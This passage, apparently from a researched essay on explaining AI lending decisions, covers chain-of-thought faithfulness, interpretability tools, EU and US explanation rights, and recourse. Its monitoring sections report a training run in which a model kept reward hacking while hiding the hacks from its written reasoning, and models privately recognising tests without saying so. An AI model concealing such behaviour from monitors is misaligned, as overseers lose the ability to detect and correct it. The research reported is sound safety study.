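But a model can do only a limited amount of computation between one piece of text and the next. On a hard problem, it may need to write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does in long multiplication. The chain is then part of the calculation, and changing it should change the answer. If this is right, chains should be more faithful on problems that are hard for the model than on easy ones.

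### Evidence from 2026

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested how much of a chain matters. They studied three models, including Gemma 4, which Google released in 2026. They cut each chain off after every sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase:

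$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Gemma 4 usually reached this point after 13% to 23% of its chain, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after 43% to 68%. The models often then wrote that they were doubting or rechecking their answers, but this had little effect on the result. A reader might find such checks reassuring even though the model had already settled on its answer.

The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on difficult mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they altered the later numbers. Altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of cases, so the later text had some effect.

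These results support both sides, because the early part of a chain often influenced the answer and the later part mostly did not. The study excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without a chain, so it provides little evidence about easy questions, where the chain is least likely to matter.

Readers cannot easily tell which steps in a model's written reasoning affected its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from just before and just after a step, and measured the step's importance as the difference in the model's chance of reaching its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake, in sentences that looked almost equally important. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it found a sign error, and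 the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Other language models did somewhat better than a simple baseline at identifying the important steps, but fell well short of what was possible. Training them for the task helped a lot when the chain of reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one.

Du and colleagues also found that chains contained important steps less often on easier problems, as the argument from difficulty predicts. But which problems are easy depends on the model. Across three sizes of the Qwen3 model, the share of responses likely to be correct from the first step onwards rose from 25% to 39%. As models improve, they may need to write down less of their reasoning.

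The most capable models show signs of this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding comes from the hint test, so they do not show whether newer models acknowledge a planted answer more or less often than the 2025 models did. They suggest that a chain of thought may reveal less about a newer model even if everything in it is accurate.

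### Using chains to monitor models

A chain that fails as an explanation may still help people catch a model misbehaving. Developers can have another model read the chains and look for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This monitoring can work even when the chains give an incomplete account of the model's reasoning, as long as the model writes down something incriminating often enough for someone to notice. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers continue it.

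Suppose a model takes five improper shortcuts during a long task and mentions each one with a probability of 0.6. If the mentions are independent, the chance that at least one appears in the chain is

$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$$

so a careful monitor will probably catch it. Now suppose the same model recommends refusing 100 loan applicants, each for one improper reason. About 40 of them would receive accounts that leave the improper reason out. The chains are equally informative in both cases, but the monitor can succeed by finding one shortcut, while each applicant needs the truth about her own case.

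However, mentions may not be independent, because a model that has learned to conceal shortcuts may conceal all five. As with tests for unfairness, evidence of misconduct in a chain of thought is good evidence that it occurred, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

Misconduct that requires complicated planning is easier for a monitor to catch, because the model may have to write the plan down to carry it out. This protection will weaken if models become able to plan more without writing.

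### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers can penalise a model during training when a monitor finds misconduct in its written reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and training rewards both changes because both raise the score.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Google did not use the run for any released model.

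According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the later 126. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

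In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from grading, the amount of writing about hacks stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it compares two runs, and a different penalty might have had a smaller effect. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

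Cheng (2026) draws attention to these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. Cheng also points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist. A model with that ability could more easily keep its chain free of anything a monitor might look for.

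The same thing could happen to explanations for customers. Suppose a bank trains a model to give better reasons by penalising every chain that mentions an applicant's neighbourhood. The model might stop using neighbourhood, or it might keep using it but write about income instead. The second outcome would be fairwashing, even if the bank had meant to make the model fairer. The bank would be safer if it did not grade the chain, checked the model's decisions directly and wrote its letters to customers separately.

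### Reading the model's internal activity

If a chain of thought leaves something out, researchers can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because it expects written reasoning to become less informative. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues in December 2025, describes a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind.

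Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It estimates how activity at one layer affects what the model will write later, and gives the result as a list of words. If "neighbourhood" kept appearing in the list while a model wrote only about an applicant's income, an investigator would have reason to check whether the neighbourhood had also influenced the answer. The estimate is an average over many positions in a large amount of text, and some of those positions add a lot of noise. An improved version groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor results.

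A second tool produces whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewarded closer reconstructions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its written output did not mention this.

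These descriptions raise the original problem again, because they are fluent text from a language model. Training rewards them for allowing a good reconstruction but not explicitly for being true, so a false detail might survive if it does not harm the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, and an investigator who used such a description against a bank would need to do the same.

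A model's internal activity can also help identify unfaithful chains. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the J-lens to follow how a model's activity changed as it wrote, and trained a classifier on chains already labelled faithful or unfaithful. Across five datasets, their method's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains) averaged about 0.75 for one model and about 0.74 for another. Guessing would score 0.5. For the first model, a language model that judged only the text averaged about 0.58.

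Internal activity contained information that the text did not, but 0.75 is too low for decisions about individual people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chains are unfaithful and the classifier is right about 75% of each kind. It would flag 75 unfaithful chains and miss 25, but it would also flag 225 faithful ones, so three-quarters of its warnings would be false. The method also depends on labels, because someone has to decide which chains are faithful before the classifier can be trained.

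Lindsey's assessment is similar. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They work best as an additional check on what a model writes. They also require access to the model's activations, which a bank usually won't have if it uses another company's model over the internet.

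### Testing the reasons one at a time

A bank without that access can still test what the model wrote. Kim and colleagues built a system that treats a draft explanation as a set of claims and checks the doubtful ones by running the model again. In one example, the draft explanation was that a player made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. The system can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the player still makes the pickaxe. If so, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

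Checking claims this way raised the faithfulness score to 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the dashboard, while fluency stayed at 0.97. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running any tests left the score at 0.18. Even the best system got more than half of its predictions wrong, though the game was complicated and the evaluator may have made mistakes.

A reason for refusing a loan would often be simpler to test. If the stated reason is a missed payment, the bank can remove the payment from the file and ask again. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the bank should run both versions several times and compare the refusal rates. If the rates are the same, the missed payment probably did not decide the case, unless another fact in the file was enough to cause the refusal on its own.

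## Do explanations help people contest decisions and hold someone responsible?

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and confirms by testing that the reason was a missed payment on her credit record. She did make the payment, but a credit agency recorded it wrongly. The explanation helps her only if the bank has to give it to her and someone then has to look at her evidence and reconsider. Whether she can count on this depends on where she lives and how much of the decision the bank automated.

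### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case concerned a much smaller sum, a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what happened when she asked why.

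CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for automated decisions. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more, but lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not enable her to understand her score. But when CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city authorities in Vienna decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new.

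CK challenged that decision in another court, which appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the formula, the value given to each fact and the ranges of data given the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year. The court saw clear signs that the agency had given CK false information. The agency's account suggested that her credit standing was very good, but she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

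In February 2025, more than five years after CK first won, the Court of Justice answered the Viennese court's questions. It held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complex. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

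The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, suggests that it could be appropriate for the agency to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The agency must explain any difference between the favourable result it sent her and the assessment that led to the refusal.

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. However, a short explanation is harder to check than the expert's list, which would have let someone with the right skills recalculate the score. CK could easily read a counterfactual, but she could not run the agency's system to check whether it was true.

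The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly solves this problem. An agency that thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge who has the formula can compare it with the explanation, probably with an expert's help. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so it left the Viennese court to decide what CK should receive.

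### When a loan officer makes the final decision

These GDPR rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other information, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

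The EU's AI Act provides another right in Article 86. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in reaching a decision, and of the decision's "main elements". She has this right if:

- the organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than a system for critical infrastructure;
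- the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way; and
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A decision need only be based on the system's output, so the bank cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an officer make the final choice. The right is subject to exceptions in EU and national law, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Article 86 will not apply where a consumer can get the explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 will therefore be used mainly where a human took part in making the decision.

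It is unsettled when people can start using this right. Before the EU changed the Act's timetable, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave a starting date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still gives that as the date when the Act became generally applicable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not amend Article 86, but it postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including those that classify them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027.

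An applicant could argue that she already has the right to an explanation, because Article 86 refers to a list that already exists. The bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. A transitional provision in the Act seems to favour the bank. It generally exempts high-risk systems that were in use before those rules apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Every credit model that banks use today would count as already in use.

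The provision could also exempt some systems permanently. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system introduced before the new date could stay outside the Act indefinitely. She was commenting on a draft, but the final text kept the rule. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but private banks have no such deadline. Banks update their credit models from time to time, so whether a model stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant changes in design.

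BEUC wants the EU to connect the right to an explanation with the right to complain. A person would first ask for an explanation and then, if it suggested that the company had broken the law, complain to the authority that enforces the Act. A company that thought it did not have to give an explanation would have to promptly give its reasons. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise whether anyone properly tested the system or supervised its use. A chart of Shapley values would not show this, because it describes how the model treated an application, not what the bank's staff did.

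### The American refusal notice

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not they used AI. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), these must be the principal reasons and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. One purpose of requiring reasons is to help people discover discrimination and correct mistakes.

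If a notice cited a missed payment, our applicant would know which record to check, but not how much the missed payment counted or whether she would otherwise have got the loan. Lenders also have considerable freedom to choose which reasons to call principal.

Federal guidance on how this duty applies to AI has become less certain. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported an earlier circular stating that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn in a single notice. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the notice did not question their content. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the notice as saying that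 the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but that the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents.

The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so a bank with an opaque model still owes the applicant accurate reasons. But in a dispute, she can no longer rely on an official statement that opacity is no excuse. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB restated the point in May 2026 in a new Circular 2026-03. The description closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so lenders should confirm with the CFPB that the new one exists before relying on it.

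Even an accurate reason helps an applicant only if the law gives her grounds to object. Suppose the bank's notice cites her rental history, which its model may be using as a substitute for race. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending, and adds that the applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the rental record. Goodwin Procter's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes changes to Regulation B that affect liability for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. If she cannot bring a disparate impact claim, she may be unable to challenge the refusal even when she knows exactly why the bank made it.

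State law may give her more. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they used AI in decisions affecting customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct errors. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover what happens after a loan is made.

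Access to all the data would help our applicant even if the bank's explanation were poor, because she could find the wrongly recorded payment herself. It would help less if every record were correct and she objected that the bank gave one late payment too much weight, because she would then need to know how the model had used the data.

### What would have to change

If the payment record is correct, the applicant may care more about getting a loan next time than about contesting the refusal. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly to give people like her a target, such as an income of £40,000, without revealing the bank's model.

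In 2020 Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined the assumptions behind such advice. They also examined the principal reasons given in American refusal notices, because these too select only a few facts about a person. One assumption is that a change in the data corresponds to an action the person can take without changing other relevant facts.

Suppose a bank gives one point for each £1,000 of income and two points for each year in the applicant's current job, and lends to anyone with at least 50 points. One applicant earns £36,000 and has been in her job for five years.

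| | Income | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the bank refuses her | £36,000 | 5 | 36 + 10 = 46 |
| In the counterfactual | £40,000 | 5 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| After she moves to a better-paid job | £41,000 | 0 | 41 + 0 = 41 |

The counterfactual is true, but if she acts on it by changing jobs, her score falls. Staying in the same job for two more years would have brought her to 50 points without a pay rise. She would not learn this from an explanation that mentions only income.

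Another assumption is that the bank can tell which changes are easiest. Wachter and colleagues scaled each feature by its usual spread, which makes income and years in a job comparable for the algorithm but does not measure how hard either would be for a particular person to change. One applicant may expect a promotion next month, while another cannot work longer hours because she cares for a parent. To give each of them suitable advice, the bank would have to learn much more about their lives. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because explanations meant to respect people's autonomy might require the bank to intrude on their privacy and decide what is good for them.

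A change can also affect more than the bank's decision. Moving to a cheaper area might improve an applicant's finances on paper but take her further from her job and family.

Finally, the advice has to remain valid while she follows it. Say she gets a raise to £40,000 after a year. She now has six years in her job and a score of 52, but the bank has raised its threshold to 54. She did everything the bank suggested and is still refused. The bank could guarantee its advice for a fixed period. It would then bear the risk of a change in its policy, but it might give vaguer advice or charge more for loans to cover that risk.

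More income always helps in the bank's formula, but it may not in a complex model, where someone who earns more than the counterfactual suggested could do worse than someone who earns exactly that amount. Barocas and colleagues also note that counterfactuals usually treat a decision as a yes or no. A real applicant may get the loan, but at an interest rate she cannot afford.

An algorithm can partly solve some of these problems by searching for actions instead of changes in the data, and by including each action's side effects. In the example, it would treat a move to a new job as both a rise in income and a loss of five years' service. But someone would have to specify how actions affect the data, and those effects differ from person to person.

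### A recommendation or an explanation?

Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien argued in 2022 that recourse is a matter of recommendation, not explanation. An explanation should help someone understand why she was refused a loan, even if the reason is a fact she cannot change. A recommendation should help her achieve a goal, and it may include steps that had nothing to do with the refusal, since she might do best to apply to a different lender.

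To judge recommendations, they use the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. It assesses how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value. People with the same resources can have different opportunities. A bicycle gives most people a way to travel, but not someone who can't ride it because of a disability or who lives where cycling is too dangerous.

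Two applicants for a bank loan who both need £4,000 more in income have equally distant counterfactuals, but only the one who can find better-paid work has recourse. This is a reason to offer people several different recommendations, so that they can choose one that suits their lives. The number of recommendations matters less than whether a person can follow them. A full-time carer advised to work more hours, find a second job or seek a promotion may be unable to do any of these.

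This standard is better than the distance between two rows of data, but harder to apply. The bank may not know enough to judge an applicant's opportunities, and she may not want to share that information. An independent adviser of the kind Vredenburgh proposes could discuss her situation without giving the bank the details. The capability approach also does not settle how much help a bank owes someone who has no realistic way to qualify. If many people are in that position, better advice will not help them much, and the solution may be to change the lending criteria or provide public support.

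Recourse also differs from contestability. An applicant who follows advice to earn more adapts to the bank's rule without challenging it. If the rule is unfair or the bank has used false data, she should not have to change anything. The most useful explanation may then be one that offers no recourse, such as a counterfactual showing that the bank would have approved her if she had been a man.

### Who gets the blame?

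Advice on what an applicant could have done differently may also suggest that the refusal was her own fault. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that post-hoc explanations can shift blame from the companies that design AI systems to the systems and the people their decisions affect.

Researchers have long worried about a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. Explanations are supposed to help close the gap by tracing a decision back to people. Lima and colleagues think explanations could instead make the system look responsible. They draw on Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons behind someone's conduct. A system that seems to give reasons for refusing a loan may therefore seem to deserve blame if the reasons are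 bad. Explanations may also make the system seem more capable or make its actions seem intentional.

The evidence that explanations lead people to blame AI systems more is indirect. Experiments have found that people blame AI systems for harmful decisions, and that they blame an AI that makes bail decisions about as much as they blame a human judge. But people do this whether or not the AI explains its decisions. The claim that explanations increase blame combines these findings with theories about how people judge one another. Testing it would require an experiment that compares the same system with and without explanations.

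The argument about affected people applies more easily to lending. A counterfactual tells a refused applicant what would have led to a different result, which seems to give her control. If she is refused again, the bank can say that she knew what to do, even though she did not choose the criteria and may be unable to meet them. Lima and colleagues give the example of someone refused a loan for lack of collateral, who gains little control from learning the reason.

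The loan officer who uses the system may also take blame that belongs to others, because the applicant met the officer and not the developers. An officer who followed a bad recommendation will seem more at fault if it came with an explanation, even a misleading one, than if the officer saw only a score.

A company could encourage these mistakes deliberately. The philosopher Alan Rubel and colleagues call it agency laundering when people use an algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect action. A bank could emphasise that "the system" found an applicant's savings too low, without mentioning that its managers decided how heavily to weigh savings. Lima and colleagues add that a company might offer explanations voluntarily to make stricter regulation look unnecessary.

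Courts can still hold a company liable no matter whom the public blames. Lima and colleagues argue that laws which conflict with people's sense of responsibility may provoke a backlash and discourage the use of beneficial systems. This is speculative and gives a court little reason to let a bank escape liability. A more direct problem is that courts usually act only when someone brings a case. An applicant who believes she was refused because she failed to save enough may never ask whether the bank did anything wrong.

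### From an explanation to a remedy

Lima and colleagues still consider explainable systems necessary for using AI responsibly, but they want explanation to be part of a larger process. They use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. On this account, a bank that sends an applicant a chart describing the model's output has not yet been accountable to anyone, because the chart doesn't tell a forum what the bank did and why.

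To make such questions answerable, they recommend reviewability, a framework from Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues. An organisation keeps records of the whole process, starting with its decision to use an algorithm and the problem it wanted to solve. For the applicant with the wrongly recorded payment, these records could show which agency supplied the data, who decided that one missed payment should count so heavily, and whether the loan officer looked at anything besides the score. The explanation "missed payment" only gives information about her, but an investigator can use the records to find the people responsible for checking and using that information.

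Records also have weaknesses. The bank writes them, so it can leave out embarrassing details, and they are useful only to someone with the authority to demand them and the time to read them. A regulator's order and a final court ruling in CK's favour did not get her an adequate explanation, because the enforcement authority accepted the agency's claim that it had done enough.

After a successful challenge, the credit agency also has to fix the record, and the bank has to reconsider the application using the right data, not just correct its explanation. By then, our applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy, in which case a new decision will not fully compensate her.

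The same mistake may affect other people. If the agency's error led the bank to refuse 200 applicants and 5% of them complain, resolving every complaint correctly would help 10 people and leave 190 wrongly refused. The bank could find the others by searching its records for refusals that relied on the same faulty data. A regulator could require that search as soon as the first complaint succeeds, so that the other applicants would not each have to discover and prove the error.

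## How should explanations be judged, if not by algorithmic scores alone?

An explanation can score well on faithfulness and still leave an applicant unable to find the payment that a credit agency recorded wrongly. Researchers often miss this kind of failure because few ask anyone to use the explanations they test. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers on explainable and interpretable models from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% included a study with users, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

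The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. An error rate of 12% could badly distort a figure of 11%, but papers usually state plainly whether they tested people, and the share was between 9% and 11% at every conference. It was about 20% at two other conferences, on computer vision and on language. The survey left out research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. About half the papers were about interpretable models, which have less need for faithfulness tests, so the share of papers with such tests is probably higher than 56% in work on post-hoc methods.

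People who use explanations are often unsure how to judge them. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests whether an explanation is plausible more than whether it is faithful to the model. About 35% had used a quantitative measure, and 12% had run a user study. Five had assumed without checking that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations. About three-quarters said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, but people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

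Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put less effort into new methods and more into deciding what explanations are for and how to test them. One objection is that many current methods are too flawed to build a theory around and would be better discarded. They reply that clear goals and tests would apply to future methods too. Critics might also say that quick experiments help practitioners sooner than foundational work, which could take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this but expect foundational work to prevent more wasted effort in the long run.

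A more serious objection is that deep learning engineers found methods that worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that those engineers could see their progress because their models made fewer errors on shared benchmarks. Explainability has no comparable measure, so researchers could produce new methods for years without knowing whether they were improving. This is a good reply, but it applies only to new methods that haven't been tested.

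### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Level | Who takes part | Example for a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The people who would use the explanation, doing their real task | Loan officers decide applications |
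| Human-grounded | Laypeople, doing a simpler task | Volunteers predict what the model will decide |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program computes a faithfulness score or counts the features in an explanation |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure what the explanation is supposed to improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do when another person writes the explanation. These tests are slow and expensive, since doctors and loan officers have little time to spare.

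In the simpler tests, volunteers might read an application and an explanation, then predict the model's decision, whether or not that decision is right. Researchers need to compare the volunteers' accuracy with a baseline. If the model approves 70 of 100 applications, someone who always answers "approved" will be right 70% of the time, so a score of 75% would show little understanding. In a harder version, volunteers see a refused application and say what would have to change for the model to approve it. Researchers can also show people two explanations and ask which is better, but this measures only which one they prefer.

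Doshi-Velez and Kim think tests without people are most appropriate after experiments have shown that the computed measure tracks something people need. They also accept such tests when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers often don't validate their measures, which leaves them with ones that are "mathematically precise but practically meaningless".

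To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people did a task with a method, and patterns across the cells would show which tasks require similar explanations. For example, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive language online both involve judging a single case quickly, whereas a scientist may study a model for days. Filling the table for 20 tasks and 15 methods would take 300 experiments, so they suggested using cheaper experiments with laypeople to test guesses about which tasks are alike.

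### Judging an explanation by its purpose

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. This differs from ordinary uncertainty. A bank can calculate the likely error in its estimate of an applicant's risk, but it cannot list every way its model might treat people unfairly. An explanation is useful if it helps someone notice a problem that the bank did not think to specify. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for an explanation if using a system has no serious consequences, or if long experience has shown that it works.

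On this view, a test should measure what the reader can do with the explanation, such as predict the model's output, find an error, make a better decision or obtain a remedy. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. In the apartment-price experiments, the people who best predicted the model's output were no better at correcting its mistakes. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map does not help determine whether the lesion is dangerous or what to do next.

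Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations: persuading people to adopt a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving models, and helping people learn over time. Adoption is a poor standard by itself because a false explanation can persuade people as well as a true one, though it is much less likely to help a developer improve a model.

They also identify seven faults that can make an explanation harmful, with an example of each from lending. The faults call for different checks.

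| Fault | Example | What someone needs in order to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation cites a fact the model does not use | The model |
| Unstable | Two runs of SHAP on one application name different main features | The explanation method |
| Irrelevant | The explanation lists every feature, though most had no effect | The model and the reader's purpose |
| Incoherent | A layperson receives a chart of SHAP values | A test with readers |
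| Unnecessary | The explanation lists 100 features when $200 more income would be enough | The reader's purpose |
| Revealing | The explanation gives away a confidential income threshold | Knowledge of what must stay private |
| Cherry-picked | The bank omits that the model would have approved a man | The explanations the bank left out |

A program can look for unfaithful and unstable explanations without involving a reader, but it can detect most other flaws only if someone first specifies who will read the explanation, what they want to do and what the bank might be hiding.

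Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the reader's mental model (their existing picture of how something works). This can't be the whole standard, because the reader may be mistaken. In one of their examples, a credit officer believes that income is the only reason to refuse a loan. The officer receives a chart of 20 features, can't make sense of it and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. An explanation that mentioned only income would have fitted the officer's beliefs better but confirmed the mistake.

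Sometimes it is better not to give an explanation. Martens and colleagues imagine a card company that explains to customers why it did not flag their transactions as fraud. At one cent per explanation and 100 million transactions a day, the company would spend about $1 million a day on explanations that customers do not want.

### Who needs what, and in what form?

A designer can use the reader's purpose to choose an explanation before testing it. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, recommend asking who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators, validators and subjects. In lending, these are the bank's developers, loan officers, auditors and applicants. Developers typically know a lot about models and little about lending, while the reverse is true of loan officers. Auditors know something about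 both, and applicants often know little about either.

An explanation should cover one decision or the whole model, depending on which the reader cares about, and should show the model's internal workings if the reader needs to see them. A designer must also consider how much access to the model the explanation method requires and how long it takes to run. The designer can then present the explanation as numbers, pictures, text or an interactive tool.

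Dhar and colleagues apply these questions to an imaginary hospital model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will return within 30 days. They choose a clinician as the reader and a ranked bar chart of SHAP values as the explanation. They acknowledge that this choice gives the patient nothing, and that a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may need different things.

SHAP values are also a weak choice here because the explanation must support a medical intervention. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that these values cannot reliably predict even how the model's output will respond to a change, and they are weaker evidence still of how the patient will respond to treatment. The clinician also cannot change a patient's past hospital stays, however large their SHAP value. The framework helps a designer avoid obvious mismatches, such as sending an applicant a page of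 numbers, but the hospital would still need to test the chart with clinicians to find out whether it improved their decisions.

### Why users' approval is an unsafe standard

The easiest way to involve people is to ask them which explanation they like, or to choose the one that draws the fewest complaints. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) tested which explanations this approach would select when a decision was unfair.

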